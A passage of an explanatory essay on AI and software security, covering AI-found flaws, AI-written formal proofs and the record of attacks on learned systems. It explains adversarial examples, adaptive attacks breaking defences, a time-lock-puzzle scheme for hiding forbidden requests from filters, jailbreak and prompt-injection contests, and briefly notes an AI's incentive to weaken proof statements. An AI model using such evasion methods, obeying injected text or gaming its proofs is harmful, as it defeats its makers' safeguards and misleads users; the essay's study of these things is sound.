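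Fixing the flaws looks like the weakest step. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, and the work meant long days for months. AI can often suggest a repair, but Stenberg found that the suggestion usually isn't completely right. Some flaws take much longer to fix. According to an October headline in Security NEXT, people had noticed signs in 2024 of a flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, but it had proved difficult to fix.

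After a maker publishes a fix, the old version stays in use until each owner replaces it. A browser can update itself within days, but a copy of curl inside a car or a television stays unfixed until the manufacturer issues an update, which may never happen. In the meantime, attackers can compare the new code with the old to see what was wrong, and AI makes that comparison easier too. Mozilla keeps its detailed reports private until most users have updated, but Firefox's source code is public, so anybody can study the fix.

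The time available to fix flaws is getting shorter. In August 2026, XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing, took six days to build a complete attack on Chrome that started from a web page and gained control outside the sandbox. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) writes in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that this would once have taken a four-person team six to nine months, and that XBOW's first attempt took two months. XBOW has an interest in making its tools look fast, but Google did pay for the attack.

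Software makers are responding by moving faster too. Firefox switched to a faster schedule in September, with a new version every two weeks. Project Zero, which gives makers a fixed time to repair a flaw before it publishes the details, will cut that time to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). A shorter deadline makes it harder for makers to put off repairs, but it also gives attackers the details sooner if a maker is late to release a repair or its customers are late to install it.

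Rushing repairs is also risky. Repairs sometimes introduce new errors, as Adams found, and an update that reaches every customer at once can do a lot of harm before anyone notices. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. That update was meant to help the software recognise new attacks, not to repair a flaw, but a hurried security fix could fail in the same way. Hospitals and factories therefore have good reason to test an update before they install it, although they must keep using the old version while they do.

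### How many have attackers used?

So far, attackers are known to have used very few of the flaws that AI has found. Mozilla reserves its "critical" rating for flaws that are public or that attackers are known to have exploited. None of the 271 flaws that Mythos found had this rating, so Mozilla knew of no attacks using them when it announced the fixes. None of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 had it either, by Security NEXT's count, although that total includes flaws that people found without AI.

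The known cases in Chrome are flaws that attackers exploited before Google could fix them. *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026) reported the sixth of the year on 3 September. By comparison, Google fixed 353 flaws in one October release.

These figures are encouraging for defenders, but they can miss attacks in two ways. A rating given on the day of the fix does not account for attacks on people who install it late. Attackers also hide what they do, as BUSBY did with flaws that often stayed secret for years. The record of attacks should become somewhat fuller, because since 11 September 2026 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.

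## Proofs written by AI, 2026

A proof can rule out flaws that a search might miss, but seL4's main proof took about 20 person-years, and few makers could commit that much labour. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof of 2009.

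### Turning a fuzzing test into a theorem

All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library comes with small test programs that pass bytes generated by the fuzzer to some of the library's functions.

Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted these tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that nothing goes wrong on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them.

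EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines "nothing goes wrong" as the program exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program if something its programmers relied on is false). Memory errors are listed separately because some, like Heartbleed, cause no crash. Claude proved that nothing goes wrong in this sense for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes its input to a library.

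### Why a small parser needs a huge proof

cJSON is a small C library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. Its fuzzing test parses the input, prints the result back as text and frees the memory. The parser itself is only a few hundred lines long, but a proof that the test never fails has to deal with all of the following:

1. To recognise the word "null", the parser compares it with the next four characters. It first checks that its current position plus 4 is no greater than the length of the text. The proof must show that this sum can't wrap around to a small number, as the buffer size did in qmail. It can't, because the position never exceeds the length, and the length is under 64 megabytes.
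2. "The position never exceeds the length" is an invariant, so the proof must show that every part of the parser that moves the position preserves it.
3. A JSON list can contain other lists, and the parser calls itself for each level. An input of 60 million opening brackets could therefore use up the memory for these calls. cJSON gives up at 1,000 levels, and the proof must show that 1,000 levels fit.
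4. cJSON relies on the standard C library to allocate memory and to convert numbers to and from text. The theorem is about the whole compiled program, so the proof must cover those routines as well, and some of them are more complicated than the parser.

The proof also has to establish what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and a compiler turns a typical line of C into several instructions. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, a program of 10,000 instructions would need about 330,000 lines.

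Working on compiled code may justify the length, because nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite old C code in a language that is easier to verify.

### Flaws that years of fuzzing had missed

While trying to write the proofs, Claude found hundreds of flaws that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. Some of the flaws had gone undetected for years.

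When a flaw could make a test crash, the theorem was false and could not be proved until somebody repaired the program. The seL4 team likewise had to repair 144 defects, but its kernel was new, whereas these libraries were already in use. The study is therefore further evidence that released software usually has flaws that outsiders can find. Its method also lets makers show that a repaired version has no more flaws of these kinds that the test can reach.

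Claude proved that the Linux kernel's copy of zlib, which compresses data, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its format. This result is stronger than the no-crash theorem, which a program could satisfy while returning the wrong data.

### What the theorems leave out

Each no-crash theorem is about one compiled RISC-V program running in a mathematical model of a single-threaded Linux process. The model leaves out errors caused by running several threads at once, problems with libraries loaded at startup, and hardware faults.

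A theorem also covers only what its test does with a library. The cJSON test never calls the functions for inserting items into a list, so the theorem doesn't rule out a crash there. The test also stops immediately if its input doesn't end with a zero byte, which marks the end of a text in C. The theorem is trivially true for such inputs, but cJSON could still read too far if a program passes it a text without the zero byte. Saying that Claude verified 123 libraries would therefore overstate the result considerably.

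Anthropic noted that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" rather than RISC-V, and with glibc, a different version of the C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a first step towards covering x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 had started the project only in mid-September, using AI models guided by human experts.

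x86 and glibc make proofs much harder. Before a simple C program even begins its own work, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the smaller C library in Anthropic's study, does on RISC-V. One of glibc's start-up steps compares two pieces of text. In musl the comparison takes 14 instructions, while the version that glibc chose for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed.

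Zellic proved a security property of one complete program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem assumes one processor model and that every request for memory succeeds. It doesn't rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, but it limits what the program may output before then. One program is far less than 123 libraries, but Zellic built the model and the proof tools to be reusable for other programs.

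### The cost of a line

seL4's team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so 180 million lines would have taken people some 18,000 years of work. This comparison makes Claude's saving look larger than it was.

A proof's length has no value in itself, and a person might have found a much shorter one. Proofs about machine code also run longer than proofs about C. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts seL4's proof at about 23 lines for each line of C, and CompCert's at about eight times the length of the compiler. The seL4 proof also established far more, since it showed that the kernel does what its specification requires. Counting lines leaves out much of the human work. Developers had already written the tests that became specifications, and the study has 15 authors.

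Comparing similar proofs is fairer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that AI wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken months by hand. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to put OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into a form that a computer can check, which OpenAI did in 17 hours. Cook's estimate depends on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page, and OpenAI's 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many AI agents can work at once. But even if either figure is badly wrong, the time saved would still be enormous.

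Developers also have to update a proof whenever they change the program, which sometimes took the seL4 team a lot of work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, suggests that they may need to worry much less about this if AI can update the proof each time.

### Has the bottleneck moved?

Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. An AI model may write an invalid proof, but the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Checkers have had errors too, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, but makers can run several. Langley adds that once the statement is correct, it hardly matters how the proof goes, as long as there is one. If both are right, whole compilers and operating-system kernels could soon have proofs. Compilers look especially suitable because everyone agrees that they should preserve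 a program's meaning.

Others have chosen smaller targets. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk but still expensive target. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, is working on it one piece at a time. It rewrote a parser in Rust, used fuzzing to compare the new version with the old, and translated the new version into Lean to prove it safe on every input.

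Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They have a commercial interest in this being true, but their examples are good. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies of its data on several servers. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In tests of several leading AI systems, nearly all the formal models they wrote of real systems had valid syntax, but the models scored only about 46% on matching the code.

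Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this problem by working directly with the compiled programs. They needed models of the processor and Linux, but not separate descriptions of each library, which might have been wrong.

When an AI does have to describe a program, people can test the description. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, line by line into Lean. They tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A different agent then had to accept the work. By 9 November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, which cover 16% of CPython, and had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

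Some of these proofs depend on conditions elsewhere in the program. One function calculates how many numbers lie in a range, such as every third number from 1 to 100, and every proof about it assumes that the step isn't zero. Somebody has to make sure that the rest of CPython never calls the function with a step of zero.

### Flaws that crash nothing

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should obey, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". The no-crash theorem has the same form for all 239 entry points because it uses only general rules. Someone who knows what the program is for has to supply the program-specific rules.

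A flaw that breaks such a rule without causing a crash is called a logic flaw. One example of such a rule comes from category.xyz, which is designing a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep together). When the network carries out a transaction it has accepted, the account that sent it must still be able to pay the fee. The account could spend its money before then, so the design requires a reserve, but it lets some accounts spend from theirs under certain conditions. If the designers had got those conditions wrong, people could have used the network without paying, and every computer would have kept running normally. After the designers had written the rule down, proving that a model of the design obeys it took four person-weeks in 2025.

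Most program-specific rules are never written down. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) called this a major obstacle to finding errors and tried to infer the rules from the code. If a program uses a pointer, the programmer must have believed that the pointer wasn't empty. If the next line checks whether the pointer is empty, the programmer must have thought that it might be. One of these beliefs is wrong, and a tool can report the contradiction without knowing which. But if the programmer of a voting system never thought about people voting twice, the code contains no contradiction for the tool to report.

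AI models can also guess what a program is supposed to do from its names, comments and documentation. Confirming that a guess is right is difficult, which is why Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption in an earlier search for flaws. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for logic flaws, both known and new. The simplest methods worked best. This helps makers, who may not need elaborate tools to start looking, but it helps attackers just as much. Someone must still decide whether each reported behaviour is wrong.

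### Specifications that nobody reads

If AI can guess a program's rules, it can also write them as a specification, write the program and prove that the program meets the specification. But if no human reads the specification, nobody knows whether it describes what the program's users would want.

The statement may even be empty, meaning that no case meets its conditions. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The test included the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. (The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45.) One system translated this with *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. A theorem that a server never leaks its key "after a valid request" would be just as easy to prove if the definition of "valid" accidentally excluded every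 request. Rewarding an AI for completed proofs also gives it an incentive to weaken statements it can't prove.

A second AI could review the specification, but it would miss some of the errors. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications for programs. If a judge had missed the same share of the first agent's errors, about 7 in every 100 statements would have passed both checks and still been wrong. This estimate is rough because the two studies concerned different tasks.

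Some checks need no human reader. Developers can break a program on purpose and see whether the proof still passes, as it did when Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests. They can search for at least one input that meets the theorem's conditions, and such a search would have exposed the empty theorem about 3^*x*. They can also compare a new program with an old one. For Anthropic's study, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The interpreter and CPython gave the same results on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases. But such a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both programs share, and none of these checks can supply a rule that nobody thought of.

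People may not have to read very much, though. As Leip points out, one review of the proof checker and the processor model covers every program, and the statements about each program are far shorter than the proofs. For memory safety, a few experts could read one general statement on everyone's behalf. For the rule about blockchain fees, someone who understands the design has to read it and work out what it still allows, or an outsider may find out first.

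## Attacks on learned systems, 2013–2026

Nobody has a proof about Claude comparable to Claude's own proofs that hundreds of library tests never crash. The argument over whether learned systems must fail therefore rests on what happened to the defences people tried and on a few theorems about what no defence could do.

### Many small changes that add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make image classifiers mislabel every picture they tried by changing it so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of them "ostrich".

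A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a black-and-white picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. For simplicity, suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one picture of a stop sign has a total of 0.3.

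1. An attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.004 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.004. That is about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital picture, too little to see.
2. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.004, or 0.00004.
3. Together the 10,000 changes lower it by 0.4. The score falls to −0.1, and the classifier no longer answers "stop sign".

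If the attacker had changed each pixel by the same amount in a random direction, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by only 0.004. In general, with *n* pixels, weights of size *m* and changes of size ε, well-chosen changes move the total by ε*mn* and random ones by roughly ε*m*√*n*. The attacker can therefore move the total further in a picture with more pixels, without changing any single pixel more.

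Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Altering the images raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible in this case, shifting brightness by up to a quarter of its full range, but people could still read the digits.

Deep neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use that in place of the weights. Testers who only add random noise would miss the problem. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still recognised about half of a set of digits under random noise so heavy that people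 could barely read them. It recognised none of the digits they had altered deliberately, even though those changes were only about a sixteenth as large.

An attacker can sometimes fool a system without a copy of it. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one digit classifier and tested them on others. Between 2% and 87% still worked, depending on the pair of classifiers.

### Defences and their defeat

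The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they generated the examples with a single step along the gradient. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) recounts that attackers who took several steps soon fooled networks trained this way.

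Researchers then proposed many other defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine from one leading conference, leaving out those that came with a proof. The designers of each claimed that it withstood an attacker who knew everything about the system. Seven worked by making the gradient useless. One way is to clean up each picture before classifying it, using an operation that has no meaningful gradient, so that the attacker can't tell which way to change the pixels. But the cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning changed nothing. With methods like this, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

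The other two were forms of adversarial training. The better one gave some real protection, classifying 47% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with the 95% that an ordinary network achieved on unaltered ones.

After this, designers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks made for the particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. This testing did not help much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen recent defences it examined, and in most cases the defended system proved no more robust than one without the defence. The attacks needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack made for an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so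 the sample is not random, but they did not drop any defence that proved hard to break.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which looks less certain now. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues reported in *AutoAdvExBench* that an AI agent had broken 13% of a collection of real defences by itself, and that an agent with a stronger model had broken 21%. AI models have improved so much since then that current ones would probably break far more.

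The usual measure of progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on the list correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked pictures and 93.6% of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary classifier is right on 99.5% of unaltered ones. On ImageNet, a collection of more varied photographs, the average robust model correctly classifies 47% under changes half that size.

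Robustness has improved a good deal since 2018 but is far from complete, and the more robust models lose some accuracy on unaltered images. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, perhaps because progress stalled or researchers moved on to language models. The true figure may also be lower than 75%, because RobustBench runs the same four automatic attacks on every model, and a person who studied one model might find attacks that succeed more often.

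A score of 100% is not a sensible goal, however. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many models of different sizes and predicted that robustness on this test would level off near 90%. They also showed attacked pictures to a small group of people, who agreed with the official labels only about 90% of the time. In the remaining cases the attack had changed the picture enough that the old label no longer fitted. The test's specification, that no change of 8/255 can alter the right answer, is therefore slightly wrong, and a model that violates it in those cases is not flawed. The best model still scores about 15 percentage points below people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that closing this gap by training larger models on more data would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors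 of the time.

### A theorem from geometry

Shafahi and colleagues found one possible deeper cause of the failures in the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. A picture with *n* pixels is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label.

On a globe of radius 1, the points within a distance of 0.1 of the equator make up about 10% of the surface, but on the corresponding sphere in 1,001 dimensions they make up more than 99%. This is because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 1,001 coordinates, each is typically only about 0.03, including the one that gives the point's height above the equator.

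Suppose a classifier labels the northern half of this sphere "cat" and the southern half "dog". If cats are spread evenly over the north, nearly every cat is within 0.1 of a point labelled "dog". No other way of dividing the sphere in half would do better, because a hemisphere has the fewest points near its edge of any region that covers half the sphere.

The theorem makes this precise. Take a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere, and pick one of its members at random. The classifier either gets that member wrong or gives a different label to some point within a distance ε of it, with a probability of at least

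1 − *V* √(π/8) e^(−(*n*−1)ε²/2)

Here *V* measures how tightly the class clusters. It is 1 if the members are spread evenly over the whole sphere, and larger if they are concentrated in part of it. With 1,001 dimensions, ε = 0.1 and *V* = 1, the probability is at least 99.6%. If *V* is 1,000, the formula's lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing about the probability.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for pictures whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Whether it applies to real pictures depends on how tightly they cluster, and they cluster tightly because neighbouring pixels are usually much alike. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result to mean that adversarial examples are almost certain when pictures have enough pixels, provided that the density of each class stays bounded. Shafahi and colleagues show why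 this condition matters by imagining a set of handwritten digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones. The enlarged pictures have four times as many dimensions, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool, because an attacker still has to change each pixel by as much as before. The density of the classes has risen just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

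The theorem also does not account for the failures on RobustBench. When each colour value can change by at most 8/255, the theorem's main formula gives a negative number, even for a class that is spread out evenly.

A more general reply is that the theorem holds for every way of labelling pictures, including a person's. It counts any nearby picture with a different label as adversarial, even one that really shows something else. But people do not usually change their minds about a photograph because of alterations they can't see. So either natural pictures cluster too tightly for the theorem to apply to changes that small, or the unavoidable failures involve larger changes, some of which would fool people too.

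The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier that can answer "I don't know", because such a classifier doesn't have to assign a label to every point in the space. An attacker could still alter pictures so that the classifier answers "I don't know", which could keep a car from recognizing a stop sign.

Before Shafahi and colleagues published their theorem, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had used similar geometry to connect adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes. It concluded that such results would not make defence impossible, because makers could defend a model by reducing its mistakes on new data. The reduction would have to be very large, however. On the sphere in 1,001 dimensions, if a classifier misclassifies one point in a million, at least half of all points are within about 0.15 of a mistake. If it misclassifies one in a trillion, that distance grows only to about 0.22. The limit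 does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question. Robustness always has some limit, but that limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how the size of a change is measured, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures.

### Behaviour that training leaves behind

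Attackers can give a language model any text they like, and are not restricted to tiny changes. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it, some text will bring it back.

They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one with probabilities *P*₊ and a badly behaved one with probabilities *P*₋. Before the model receives any text, the bad source has a small weight α. Once it has received a text *s*, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

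α/(1−α) × *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*)

Any text that is likelier to come from the bad source than from the good one raises these odds. If each further sentence of such text adds at least β to the logarithm of the ratio on average, the odds grow exponentially, and a text of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4)/β

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within δ of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

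The result is discouraging because the length of text an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and δ is 0.01, about five sentences are enough. Further training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated values of β between 5 and 20 for models of the Llama family. They also proved that related precautions have limited effect. If the maker places standing instructions before every conversation, the extra text an attacker needs is only proportional to the length of those instructions. Choosing the best of *k* answers adds just (ln *k*)/β sentences.

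The theorem assumes that the bad source keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before, and that each sentence makes it easier to tell from the good source. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour is not enough to meet these assumptions. If a model gave a harmful answer one time in a billion regardless of what anyone wrote to it, no text would make that answer more likely. Real models respond to context far more than that, so treating them as a mixture of the two sources may be a fair approximation. Wolf and colleagues tested it with specially trained copies of a model standing in for the two sources, because nobody knows how to extract such sources from a real model.

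Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might serve as a safeguard. This seems weak, since their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack to succeed, but shorter prompts might also work. A limit of five sentences would also make most models useless. A better reply is that the theorem concerns a model with fixed weights and nothing around it, whereas makers can also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

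### Requests that a filter can't recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models such filters can't work. Its main theorem relies on a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle. Anyone can lock a message in the puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a long series of calculations that have to be done one after another.

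In this argument, an attacker hides a forbidden request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent message. The filter has to be much faster than the model, or it would cost as much to run. It therefore doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and it can't distinguish the message from a harmless one without solving it. The model has enough time, so it solves the puzzle and answers the request.

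In one respect this goes further than the undecidability theorems, because a single model defeats every fast filter. But Ball and colleagues had to construct that model, and they admit its behaviour is contrived. A maker has no reason to build a model that solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. They answer that weaknesses that looked artificial have mattered before, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through such a flaw. They have a point, because makers of learned systems don't choose each behaviour and can't easily list the ones that training produced.

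The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that runs as long as the model or can inspect the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would itself need checking, and they ask why one wouldn't use it in place of the model. This objection isn't decisive, because a maker might reasonably find it easier to train a model to judge requests than to train one that does everything users want. Ball and colleagues also have versions of the theorem in which much slower filters also fail, but in those the model and the attacker cooperate using a cryptographic key.

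A second filter can examine the answers. If the model replies to a disguised request with plain instructions for making a poison, the filter can recognise them however well the request was disguised. Ball and colleagues prove a theorem about such filters too, but only for harm that is hard to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They agree that a filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise.

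### The record for language models

None of the three theorems shows that the makers of real language models must fail, so the record of attempts to break those models is stronger evidence. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its maker tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked.

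*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier experiments on image classifiers to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attackers. Two of the prompt-injection defences let through about 1% of a standard, fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants, who beat every scenario.

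This was a severe test because Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and asked whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also tested the defences one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. Unlike with image classifiers, human attackers often still did better than automatic methods, so a defence that passes every automatic test may fail as soon as the public gets access to it.

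Anthropic has tested a combined system in public. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check both requests and answers for a few dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic first offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any forbidden question. To qualify, a jailbreak had to produce answers to all ten questions on a list. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody succeeded. But that version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a successor that cost much less to run and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and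 found one high-risk vulnerability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had examined. But the time its experts needed had risen sharply. For requests about biological weapons, they took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Seven hours of work would deter most casual users but would hardly stop a well-funded group, although such a group might be less skilled than the institute's experts.

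The largest published prompt injection contest took place in the spring of 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded, and no agent withstood them all. Attackers can also keep trying. If the attempts were independent, a person who made 100 of them would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The results fit the claim that language models are practically certain to be broken after release, at least in 2025 and by people who tried hard. They also show that makers can make jailbreaks much harder, which one would not expect from the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the makers added filters instead of relying only on training the model.

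### What repair means

Anyone who read the repair for Heartbleed could see that it would stop every message with a false length. A jailbreak has no such repair. The maker can train the model further on the successful text and others like it, which slightly changes a huge number of weights that also determine how the model behaves on every other subject. Afterwards the model may refuse the original text, but nothing proves that it will refuse a paraphrase, and it may also have started to refuse harmless questions.

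Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, cite evidence that further training can disrupt a model's safeguards, which means it can undo earlier repairs. They recommend that makers keep a growing collection of past attacks that every new version must block and harmless requests that it must allow. Software developers keep similar tests for old bugs. But passing these tests shows only that the model handles the texts in the collection.

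Makers who run a language model on their own servers have an advantage over most makers of software. They can watch for attempted jailbreaks, close accounts and add a new filter, in principle within hours, and the change reaches every user at once, unlike a fix for the copies of curl in cars. They lose this advantage if people can download the model, because they can't recall the copies. Monitoring also catches only the attempts they recognise, and people who find a jailbreak may use it without publicising it.

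### When repeated repair would be enough

Majumdar and Chavan work out when a cycle of discovery and repair would be enough. Suppose that there are *N* possible attacks and that in every round of testing the maker has a chance of at least *q* of finding each one that remains. Suppose also that every repair works and that no later change undoes it. Then the chance that any attack remains after *t* rounds is at most

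*N*(1 − *q*)^*t*

which shrinks towards zero. With a million attacks and a *q* of 1%, the maker can be 99% sure of having repaired them all after about 1,840 rounds.

But a *q* of 1% is a demanding assumption when there are a million attacks, since it means finding about 10,000 of them in the first round. If the maker instead tries one attack at random in each round and repairs only that one, repairing all million takes 14.4 million rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 1,000 families of equal size, and each repair deals with a whole family, the average drops to about 7,500 rounds. People could send a language model far more than a million different texts, so only general repairs could be enough. Retraining sometimes generalises in this way, but nobody can tell in advance how far.

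The number of possible attacks may also keep growing, for example because newer models accept longer texts or can use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that the maker may then eventually block every particular attack and still leave users exposed to some attack at every moment.

Even so, the maker may be able to make attacks unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits itself first and the other responds. The maker chooses a rate *m* at which it finds a flaw by itself, and a rate μ at which it repairs the flaw once somebody has started to exploit it. The attacker sees both and chooses an amount of effort *a*, at a cost of *c* per unit. Each unit of effort finds the flaw at a rate *r*, and a working attack earns *v* a day. The attacker's expected profit is

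(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

The first factor is what a working attack earns before the maker repairs the flaw, which takes 1/μ days on average. The second is the chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the maker does. The first small amount of effort brings in *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit, and further effort brings in less, so attacking never pays if

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*

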